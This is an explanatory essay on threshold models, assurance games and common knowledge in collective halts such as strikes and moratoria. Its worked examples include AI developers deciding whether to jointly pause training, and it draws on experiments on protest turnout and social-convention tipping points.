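# Threshold Models and Common Knowledge in Collective Halts and Refusals

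## Collective halts as a problem of coordination

A collective halt is a joint decision to stop some activity, where each party will stop only if enough of the others do. Examples include strikes, moratoria on whaling, agreements among scientists not to pursue a line of experiments, and proposals that AI companies jointly pause training new models. The parties may all want the halt and still fail to achieve it. Much of the theory concerns why this happens and what would change it.

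Helmet use in ice hockey is a small example of a coordination problem. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins took a stick to the head in 1969, Newsweek printed players' reasons for still skating without helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one no matter what anybody said, but the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) noted in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that Boston's television viewers knew he still played without one. In secret ballots, players almost always favour a helmet rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

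An actor is whoever makes the choice, whether a player, an employee, a company or a government. A halt means stopping an activity, such as training a model, temporarily or permanently. A refusal is narrower, since the actor declines a particular task, customer or use while other work continues. An actor's threshold is the smallest number or share of others who must join before that actor prefers to join. An equilibrium is a level of participation at which nobody wants to change their choice, given what the others do. Hockey without helmets was an equilibrium, but whether a fully helmeted league would have been another depends on why the players went without them.

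### Two games that look alike

The players quoted in Newsweek gave different reasons for not wearing helmets. Some feared ridicule, and others believed that a helmet would make them play worse. If ridicule is the only obstacle, it disappears once everyone wears a helmet, and each player is then content to keep his on. But if helmets make players worse, any player can gain by taking his off even when everyone else wears one. Game theorists call a situation with this lasting temptation a prisoner's dilemma. If each party instead prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, they call it an assurance game or stag hunt.

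Take two rival firms, A and B, each deciding whether to halt a risky line of work. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs might be these:

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by halting and 2 by continuing. So A continues either way, and B reasons likewise. The only equilibrium is for both to continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer to halt together and get 3 each.

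An assurance game differs from this by a single swap. As Heckathorn (1996) describes it, the two most valued payoffs change places:

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to halt if B halts, and to continue if B continues. There are two equilibria, and both firms prefer the one where both halt. They may still fail to reach it, because continuing guarantees a payoff of at least 2, while halting alone gives a payoff of 0.

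Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's halting. The expected payoff is 4p for halting and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for continuing, so halting is better only when p exceeds 2/3. A firm that would welcome a joint halt but sees only a 50% chance that the other will halt keeps working, and two such firms will each confirm the other's doubts. The exact threshold depends on how badly a lone halter fares. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, the threshold drops to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, halting is better only if 3p exceeds 2 + 2p, which would require p to be greater than 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no amount of trust in B makes halting the better choice there.

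The two games need different remedies. Schelling separated improvements that hold by themselves, once everyone confidently expects them, from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everybody else's. In the self-sustaining cases, talk may be enough. The two games are hard to tell apart from outside because in both, everyone continues while sincerely saying that a joint halt would be better. This is a reason to be cautious in judging which game AI companies are in.

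### Free riders

The standard argument for pessimism comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He defined a collective good as one that, if anyone in a group consumes it, the others cannot feasibly be kept from consuming. In his leading example, a competitive industry, all the firms want a higher price, which requires lower output, but each wants the others to do the cutting. A firm too small to move the price would sell less at the old price if it cut output alone. Olson concluded that self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest without coercion or some separate reward, even if they all agree on what that interest is. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that this conclusion soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes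 the structure of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

The safety that a halt brings is often a collective good of this kind, since a firm that keeps working enjoys it too. But Olson's conclusion was about large groups, which he defined as those where one member's conduct makes no noticeable difference to any other member. He considered the objection that a rational person will contribute because others will stop if he does not. He thought this plainly wrong in a large organisation, where nobody notices one missing subscription. In a small one, a member who defects raises everyone else's costs and may cause them to quit too, so a member who foresees this may keep paying. "He might; or he might not," Olson wrote, and he left the outcome indeterminate. A halt among a handful of companies falls in that indeterminate range. A petition among thousands of employees looks more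 like the large group, though signatures are easier to notice than most contributions.

The pessimistic conclusion also need not hold when joining becomes less risky or more rewarding as others join, as happens in many halts. An employer can easily dismiss one striker, but not a thousand. The useful question is then how many others each actor needs before joining.

### From payoffs to thresholds

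In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) objected that a two-person game can represent a crowd only if everyone in it has the same preferences. He also objected to the assumption that everyone chooses at once. He replaced the payoff table with one number for each actor, the threshold, which is the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

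Suppose ten identical firms are considering a halt. If no others halt, a firm gets a payoff of 20 by continuing and 8 by halting. Each other firm that halts raises every firm's payoff by 2, because the common danger shrinks. It adds a further 3 for a firm that has also halted, because one fewer rival is taking that firm's customers.

| Other firms halting | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from halting | Advantage of halting |
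|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 3 | 26 | 23 | −3 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| 9 | 38 | 53 | +15 |

If k other firms halt, a firm gains an extra benefit B(k) = 3k by joining them rather than staying out, at a cost of c = 12. The threshold is the smallest k for which B(k) > c, which is 5, or five-ninths of the other firms. The 2 that every firm receives from each halt doesn't affect the threshold, because a firm gets it whether or not it joins. As Olson argued, such a benefit can be very large and still give nobody a reason to join.

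Firms with different costs have different thresholds. A firm with a cost of 6 needs only three others to halt with it. A firm with a cost of 30 stays out even if all nine others halt, because 27 is less than 30. A firm that gains by halting alone has a threshold of 0. If every firm gains by halting alone, there is no dilemma, and Heckathorn calls this the privileged game. Granovetter expected thresholds to vary among strikers too, with untenured teachers having higher thresholds than tenured ones.

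A threshold here is the number of others who must participate before an actor will join. A firm with a threshold of 5 is willing to be the sixth participant. Some models also include the actor in the count, so their thresholds are one higher.

A halt can benefit its participants and still be too small to last. If four of the ten firms halt, each earns 23, which is more than the 20 it would earn if nobody halted, but any one of them could earn 26 by going back to work. If six firms halt, each earns 33 and would earn only 30 by going back, so none has a reason to leave. Schelling drew attention to this gap between a halt that benefits its participants and one that lasts, and described it as an element of the prisoner's dilemma inside a situation with two equilibria.

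The derivation assumes that an actor who has joined does not leave as numbers grow. Granovetter gave the counterexample of a cautious rioter who joins when half the crowd has joined but leaves at 90% for fear of reprisals. A firm might likewise halt alongside most of its rivals, then resume because the empty market is too tempting. A threshold describes an actor's disposition to act, not what the actor believes is right, and two actors can share a threshold for quite different reasons. Some simultaneous stops don't really involve thresholds. People who open their umbrellas when rain begins are mostly responding to the rain, and companies that all stop because a law has come into force are likewise responding to the law.

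### What each actor knows about the others

An actor that knows how many others will join a halt can use its threshold to decide whether to join too. Often it doesn't know, and has to guess who else is willing. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, each student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late. The lateness is mutual knowledge, but each student may think the others don't know about it. An announcement to the full room would make it common knowledge. Similarly, ten firms could each be willing to join a halt while expecting that none of the others would.

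These ideas came together between 1960 and 1978, from several disciplines. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examined how people coordinate on what they expect each other to expect. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), he recalled that he and his companions had once separately worked out where they would meet if they lost each other in a strange city, and found that they had all picked the same place. Olson's book followed in 1965. The philosopher David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, analysed social conventions as regularities that solve recurring coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, though Hume had seen the importance of mutual knowledge in 1740. Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* and Granovetter's article both appeared in 1978, and the article took the notion of a threshold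 from Schelling's earlier work on residential segregation. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling looked for the equilibria a group could have, while Granovetter asked which one it would reach if it started with nobody taking part, given how thresholds are spread across the group.

### Lasting, and holdouts

Granovetter's running example was a riot, which ends within days but leaves lasting damage. A halt is harder because it accomplishes little unless it lasts, so its members in effect decide again every week whether to stay in, while their costs mount. Each departure can then prompt others, a process Granovetter called a reverse bandwagon. If all ten firms above halt, four can leave and the remaining six will still prefer to stay. But if only six halt, one departure leaves the other five indifferent, and after a second the remaining four all prefer to go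 back to work.

The other difficulty is the holdout, the actor who keeps working while others halt. Olson showed that a single firm can undo an agreement to restrict output, whereas bystanders do not undo a riot. The firm that stays out expands to profit from the higher price, and whatever it gains the others lose. If the others keep restricting output anyway, theirs can fall to nothing for the holdout's benefit. Such agreements therefore tend to need every firm, which gives each one great bargaining power and a motive to sign last. Olson allowed an exception where the holdout's costs rise steeply as it expands. In that case, one holdout costs the other firms money but does not destroy the agreement.

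The danger from a holdout depends on how much of the abandoned work it can take over. Schelling's example of a whaling fleet shows why. If whalers want a lighthouse, a large enough group can share the cost and come out ahead, however many others use the light for free. If they want to save the whales, the outcome depends on how many ships still hunt without limit. If enough do, the whalers who hold back are no better off for it, however many they are. The same is true of refusals. A supplier that turns down a contract changes little if a competitor can quickly fill it.

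## How the spread of thresholds decides who joins

When a few actors halt, others follow only if those few are enough to meet somebody else's threshold. Granovetter reduced the problem to one line of arithmetic. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. By the next step, everyone with a threshold of r(t) or lower will have joined, so

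r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% of a crowd has joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. More generally, if a share r has joined, the share at the next step is F(r), the share of people with thresholds of r or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. In this simple version nobody leaves, so participation never falls and always settles at some level.

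Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, so the riot would end with one person. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined the newspapers reporting "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and a lone "demented troublemaker" in the second.

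### Seven developers

The same thing can happen in a much smaller group. Suppose seven AI developers, the companies that train models, are considering a halt. In the unbroken list, their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In the gapped list, the developer with threshold 1 is slightly more cautious and wants two others to halt first, so the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The table shows how many developers have their thresholds met at each level of participation.

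| Developers already halting | Thresholds met, unbroken list | Thresholds met, gapped list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |

With the unbroken list, the halt grows by one developer at each step until all seven have joined, but with the gapped list it stops at one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states the general condition for a cascade to reach all N members of a group. At every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L members must have thresholds of L or lower. The gapped list fails only at L = 1, where one developer has halted and no one else's threshold is met.

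A full halt is still an equilibrium for the gapped list. If all seven developers had halted, each would see six others halting, which meets even the highest threshold. If a second developer halted for any reason, the rest would follow. Pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed are one way to get past such a gap.

The position of the gap determines which developers are worth persuading. If one of the two developers with threshold 2 came down to 1, the halt would grow from one participant to seven. If the most reluctant developer came down from 6 to 2, nothing would change. A group with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 also stalls at one participant, though its average threshold is only 1.7, while the unbroken list from 0 to 6 has an average of 3 and brings in all seven. The game theorist Michael Chwe has argued that this extreme sensitivity to the early joiners depends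 on assuming that people never communicate in both directions.

### Reading the diagram

Granovetter also solved the problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of people who have joined, and the curve F shows the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. A 45-degree diagonal marks where the two shares are equal. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to join than have joined, so participation rises. Where it lies below, fewer are willing, and participation falls if people are free to leave.

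Each point where the curve meets the diagonal is an equilibrium, but not all equilibria are stable. An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below it. If a few people drop out, participation falls to a level where the curve is above the diagonal, so they or others come back. If a few extra people join, participation drifts down again. An equilibrium is unstable if the curve crosses from below the diagonal to above it, because a small change in participation then leads to further change in the same direction. This unstable point is the critical mass, the level a halt must get past before it can grow by itself.

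According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling drew F as a smooth curve and applied it to seminar attendance, applause and pick-up volleyball games. Turnout for a volleyball game can settle at zero or at a full court, with an unstable point in between. Granovetter's process stops at the lowest stable point, even if better ones lie beyond it.

His most surprising result comes from a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25. He kept the mean fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread. As the spread grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. With still wider spreads, it declines gradually towards 50, because half the crowd ends up ready to riot alone and the other half will never riot.

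The diagram explains the jump. At a standard deviation of 12, the curve drops below the diagonal at about 4 people and rises back above it at about 9. A riot that starts from nobody stops at about 4, but one that got past 9 would grow to include almost everyone. A wider spread puts more people at very low thresholds, which raises the lower end of the curve. At a standard deviation of 12.2, the curve just touches the diagonal at about 6 people, and above 12.2 the riot grows until nearly everyone has joined. So disagreement can help a halt to start. A group with a few enthusiasts and a few firm opponents may get further than one in which everybody is mildly sympathetic.

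### Why the outcome is a poor guide to willingness

Two groups with almost the same preferences can thus behave very differently, and an observer who sees only the result will tend to attribute the difference to their attitudes. Granovetter warned against this inference, and chance makes it even less reliable. He imagined a city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, with crowds of 100 gathering at random. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

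If each of the seven developers is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 6, independently of the others, there are 823,543 possible combinations. In 34% of them, nobody has a threshold of 0, so the halt never begins. In 32%, the halt reaches all seven developers, and in the remaining 34% it starts but stops before all seven join.

A large riot that is unlikely at any one gathering can become likely over many. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering will probably see none, while a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the size of a city's black population was the main predictor of its racial disorders in the 1960s. Granovetter suggested that this might be because more people meant more incidents that could spread. By the same reasoning, one failed attempt at a halt is weak evidence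 that the next will fail.

Personal ties can also change the result. Granovetter's group simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to what their friends did than to what strangers did. In the crowd with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, the most common outcome was then a single rioter instead of a complete cascade of 100. The crowd with no one at threshold 1 hardly changed, and rarely produced more than five or ten rioters.

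High participation can also mislead about what people want. Granovetter cited the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not particularly want to commit crimes, but none could admit it without losing status, so each joined in once others had.

### Adding some randomness

In Granovetter's model, people act as soon as their thresholds are met and never before. Real people follow thresholds less strictly. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* notes that people often adopt a behaviour when only one of their contacts has done so, and that an additional adopting contact raises the adoption rate by less than a factor of five.

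That 2018 paper takes the pattern as a sign either of chance in people's decisions or of large differences between them.

One might expect randomness in each person's behaviour to make the group harder to predict. Macy and Evtushenko found that it can do the opposite. They replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of taking part,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both in percent, and m sets how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold. At m = 0.2, a person with a threshold of 25% has a 12% chance of taking part when 15% of the group is in, and an 88% chance when 35% is. They also allowed people to leave.

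Macy and Evtushenko then drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's normal distribution, at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. Without randomness in people's decisions, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others failed. With randomness, practically all of them reached it within 25 steps, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and the cascade could continue past a gap in the thresholds. People who join early by chance can also start a cascade in a group that has too few instigators, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. In such groups, randomness can make the outcome harder to predict but success more likely.

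The effect of randomness depends heavily on group size. In groups of 1,000, full participation took only about ten steps. In groups of ten, randomness barely helped. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the outcomes was still 21 percentage points, against 27 without randomness. Small groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might join early. Suppose that everyone still waiting has a 1% chance of joining early at each step. The chance that at least one person does so in a given step is 63% in Granovetter's gapped crowd, where 99 people are waiting, but 6% among the six waiting developers. Organizers of a petition among thousands of employees can therefore count on someone signing unexpectedly, while organizers of a halt among seven companies may wait a long time for a company to join early.

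### Committed minorities

Some people act without waiting for anyone, and a common claim is that they can get the rest of a group to join if they make up about a quarter of it. This claim comes from an experiment on naming in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Members saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know their group's size.

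Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and kept using it until the end. In five groups the confederates made up 21% of the members or fewer, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups they made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority of the other players adopted the new name each time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

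Centola and colleagues explained the result with a model in which each player uses the name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters. It puts the tipping point at roughly 24%, but the figure moves with the length of memory. It is a little over 10% if people remember four encounters and about 40% if they remember a hundred. The researchers themselves said that 25% is not a universal value. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* reports estimates

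 in its 2024 review of the field that run from 3.5% to 40%. In a model by Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, the necessary minority can be very small, and it depends in a complicated way on the size of the groups in which people interact.

The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on the convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar test with language models in place of people. A committed minority could overturn a convention, but it had to be larger when the models favoured the established name. Populations of one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, abandoned the less favoured name without any committed minority.

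The 25% figure from the naming game is a poor guide to a costly halt. The two names were equally good, so a player lost nothing by switching once the others had switched. A developer that halts loses revenue and perhaps its market position, and some developers may prefer to continue even if all the others stop. Centola and colleagues did simulate players who valued the old name twice as much as the new one, and a committed minority could still get the new name adopted. But those players still gained by matching a name once it was common enough, whereas a developer may gain by doing the opposite of its rivals.

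Players who resisted the confederates also lost 10 cents each time they met one and used the old name. A developer that halts imposes no such penalty on those that continue, and may even leave them its customers. The confederates did not have to worry about their own losses, but a company that halts alone must justify the halt to its investors for as long as it lasts.

Even without these differences, the number of committed actors would not determine how many others join. Suppose the seven developers have thresholds of 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Two of them, or 29%, halt unconditionally, which is more than the supposed critical share. Nobody follows, because each of the others will halt only if at least three developers already have.

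### Can anyone measure a threshold?

All these calculations start from known thresholds, but a threshold is a disposition and is hard to observe before somebody acts on it. Granovetter called it tautological to infer thresholds after a cascade by assigning each participant a threshold equal to the number who joined earlier. This procedure fits any sequence of events. If the halt spreads, the thresholds must have been close together, and if it stalls, there must have been a gap.

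Granovetter proposed that researchers relate the order in which people in some groups joined to their education, position or attitudes, then use the results to work out likely thresholds and predict behavior in groups that had not yet faced the choice. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated the relationship in 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. When personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the method did worse than ordinary regression without a threshold model. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were nearly perfect. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the period had begun, and may have reflected adoption instead of explaining it.

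Laboratory experiments avoid the circularity better because researchers can set the payoffs and derive the thresholds before anyone acts. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) had participants weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the cost of not conforming, while preferences in the group gradually changed. In 96% of cases, their threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when the payoffs are known, but outsiders don't know the payoffs for companies considering a halt.

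Field data can also make thresholds look higher than they are. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three people who all watch one another. One has a threshold of 0 and the others have thresholds of 1. The first acts, and then one of the others follows. When the last person acts, an observer counts two people who have already acted and records a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The count is correct only if the person had held out when one fewer person had acted. Berry and Cameron proved that in virtually all such processes on complex networks, some thresholds are impossible to measure correctly even when every step is visible, and the error is always an overestimate.

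The error can be large. In one simulation by Berry and colleagues, everyone had a threshold of 20% of their contacts, but the usual method produced estimates spread almost evenly from low to high. Among 50 hashtags on Twitter, about 20% of first uses had uncertain thresholds, and for about two in five hashtags, changing the method reversed the conclusion about whether peers encouraged adoption. To correct the error, Berry and colleagues fit a model to the people whose thresholds are certain and use it to estimate the rest. This requires many people and information about what distinguishes them.

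Seven developers provide little data for estimating a distribution of thresholds. A company whose board meets once a quarter may announce its halt after four others have, even if two would have been enough. Its threshold may also be different next time, since Granovetter treated thresholds as specific to a situation and dependent on what people stand to gain or lose in it. A stalled halt gives even less information. If one developer halts and six continue, an observer can infer only that one participant was not enough for the six. All six might have joined after one more halt, or none might ever have joined.

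## What each additional participant adds to a halt

How much an actor achieves by halting often depends on how many others have already halted. In the earlier example of ten firms, each halt reduced the common danger by the same amount, so this benefit didn't affect any firm's threshold. But the first firm to halt may achieve almost nothing while its rivals carry on, and the last may remove most of the danger. In other cases, the first few actors to halt produce most of the benefit.

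*A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) describes these patterns with a production function, which relates total contributions to the amount of the collective good they produce. Its example is telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80%, and the sixth call brings it to only 90%. This function is decelerating, because each call adds less than the one before. In a poor area with little political influence, the function is accelerating: the first 20 calls bring the chance to 1%, the next 20 to 10%, and the 20 after that to 90%. In both areas, a resident gains by calling if the increase in the chance of a repair, multiplied by what the repair is worth to them, exceeds the cost of the call.

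### Five developers

Suppose a complete halt is worth 100 to each of five developers, A to E, and halting costs them 4, 6, 12, 22 and 40 respectively. They decide in turn, starting with A, and each halts if its halt adds more to the shared benefit than it costs. The numbered columns show what each successive halt adds.

| How the benefit grows | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Who halts | Who halts if A does so regardless |
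|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Decelerating | 50 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Accelerating | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 50 | nobody | all five |
| Step at three | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | nobody | A only |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | nobody | A only |

With a linear function, each developer makes the same choice whatever the others do. A, B and C halt, and D and E do not.

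With an accelerating function, A's halt would add 3 at a cost of 4, so A waits, and so does everyone else. The developers' thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. None is 0, so a cascade cannot begin. If A halts anyway, a second halt would add 7, more than B's cost of 6, so B halts and the others follow. The full halt then lasts, because a developer that left would lose 50 to save at most 40. Oliver and colleagues thought that most opportunities for collective action have start-up costs of this kind. They expected to see "a lot of nothing going on" where people have similar and modest interests.

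Somebody may still start if they expect their contribution to prompt others. Oliver and colleagues imagine a homeowner, Jones, who will lose $30,000 if the local school closes. Giving $10,000 to a legal fund raises the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth only $468 to him. But if his gift prompts others to give the remaining $90,000, he comes out $20,000 ahead. He has to predict their response correctly, though, and few people know enough about their neighbours to do that.

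*Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) examined a less demanding way to start, in which a small coalition acts only if all its members agree. In the accelerating case, A and B together would add 10, which is more than either one's cost. They would halt as a pair, though neither would halt alone, and C, D and E would then join them. Centola noted that no critical mass can have this effect in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

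In the decelerating case, actors become less willing to halt as others join. C will halt if at most two others have, D if at most one has, and E only if nobody has. Each has a ceiling, the maximum number of others who can have halted, whereas a threshold in Granovetter's model is a minimum. Economists call decisions strategic substitutes when other people's joining makes an actor less willing to join, and strategic complements, which cascades require, when it makes the actor more willing.

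With substitutes, the order of joining matters. If the most reluctant developers decided first, E, D, C and B would all halt, and A would stay out because a fifth halt adds only 3. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, groups contributed as much as 20% to 30% less when the most interested members gave first than when the least interested did. Donors who offer to match other people's gifts use this effect by making the less interested give first. Matching suits a fund better than a halt because donors can't take their money back, whereas E can resume work after the others have halted. E would do so, since its own halt now adds only 7 and it loses 40 by halting.

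A steeply decelerating function can also leave a group with more willing contributors than it needs. In another version of the school example, the first $10,000 buys a 90% chance of success and the next $10,000 adds only two percentage points. Of the 1,000 homeowners, about 630 care enough to help pay the first sum, and none care enough to help pay the second. Each of the 630 may hope somebody else will pay. Oliver and colleagues expected that someone would usually pay if the good was valuable enough. Oliver had found that active members of neighbourhood organisations were less likely than token members to believe their neighbours would act.

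With a step at three, any three of the five developers can sustain a halt, because each of them would lose 100 by leaving. But every developer would rather be one of the two that keep working. Such a halt is hard to start, and once it looks likely, the developers have a reason to wait for others to join.

Many real production functions are S-shaped, with each additional participant adding more than the last at first and less later. An organiser may first meet people who think too few have joined, and later people who think enough have.

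Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that larger groups act less often than smaller ones if the cost of a collective good rises with the number who share it. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more often, because they are more likely to include a few people with unusual interest and resources. For example, a lawsuit to save a school costs about the same however many families benefit. A halt, by contrast, becomes harder as an industry grows, because each new developer is one more that may have to stop.

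### When the least cooperative actor sets the result

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, described a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. A citizen who neglects his dike floods himself along with everyone else, so he has less temptation to free-ride than Olson's free riders, who could rely on other people's contributions. However, everyone's safety depends on the least careful builder.

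If a halt is meant to prevent a dangerous technology from being built, a single developer that keeps working may be enough to defeat it. A partial halt can still gain time if each developer that stops slows the field.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested a weakest-link game in the laboratory. In groups of 14 to 16, each player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone choosing the same number was an equilibrium, whichever number it was. The best equilibrium for every player was 7, which paid $1.30 each, while 1 paid 70 cents each. But a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

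About a third of the players chose 7 in the first round. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players chose 1. Pairs did much better, and most of those who kept the same partner settled on 7.

The number of people each player had to rely on explains part of the difference. If a player expects everyone to choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 pays more on average only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the player needs just over 50% confidence that the partner will choose 7. With 15 others deciding independently, the player needs more than 95% confidence in each. Under the same assumptions and payoffs, each of seven developers would need about 89% confidence in each of the other six.

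Companies can talk to one another, which the players could not, and this should make a joint halt easier. But all the players stood to gain if everyone chose 7, whereas some real developer may continue even if all the others halt. In a weakest-link halt, one such developer is enough to make the halt fail.

### When larger numbers keep people away

Many models of protest assume that decisions to participate are complements, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to, because a large crowd is safer, more enjoyable or more likely to win. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with students in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many of the other participants in the study they thought were planning to.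 In fact, 17% were planning to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the 1,234 students who completed the study.

After receiving the figure, students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of the others' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points. Their own turnout was 2.1 points lower than the 3.5% among similar students who had not received the figure. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates by about 9.5 points, and their turnout was 6.4 points higher than the 0.9% in their comparison group.

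Neither a wish to please the researchers nor a belief that a popular march must be a good one easily explains this result, since either should have made students more willing to march when they learned that more of the others planned to than they had guessed. But the finding rests on only 37 marchers, 3% of the students. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the figure marched, against one of the 113 who did not. The fall in turnout among those who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10% level. Students also reported their own turnout, although a separate test suggested that they answered truthfully about non-violent opposition to the government.

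The students believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. If they saw a large turnout as a public good, they may have left it to others to provide. Some may also have wanted to show their convictions, and attending a small march shows them more clearly. Cantoni and colleagues did not establish which reason mattered most. They suspected that higher expected turnout is more likely to discourage people from joining in long-running movements under partly free governments, and that it may mostly encourage them in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed.

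In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) found both patterns at the same events. They recruited 1,464 people through Facebook advertisements before rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Some supported the AfD and others the left-wing counter-protests. Each person saw a randomly chosen high or low expert forecast of each side's turnout, which in Berlin was 10,000 or 5,000.

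A high forecast for their own side lowered the share of respondents who intended to go by 6.1 percentage points on the right and raised it by 5.8 points on the left. The forecast for the opposing side made no measurable difference. These results mainly concern intentions. To check behaviour, the researchers asked people to send photographs of themselves at the protest. A few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt, and only the increase on the left was statistically significant.

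Hager and colleagues tentatively suggested that the left-wing supporters had stronger social reasons to go. They knew more people who protested, had been to more protests themselves and were more likely to find protests fun. Berlin's clubs turned the counter-protest into a street party, which a bigger crowd probably improves, while the AfD rally offered speeches.

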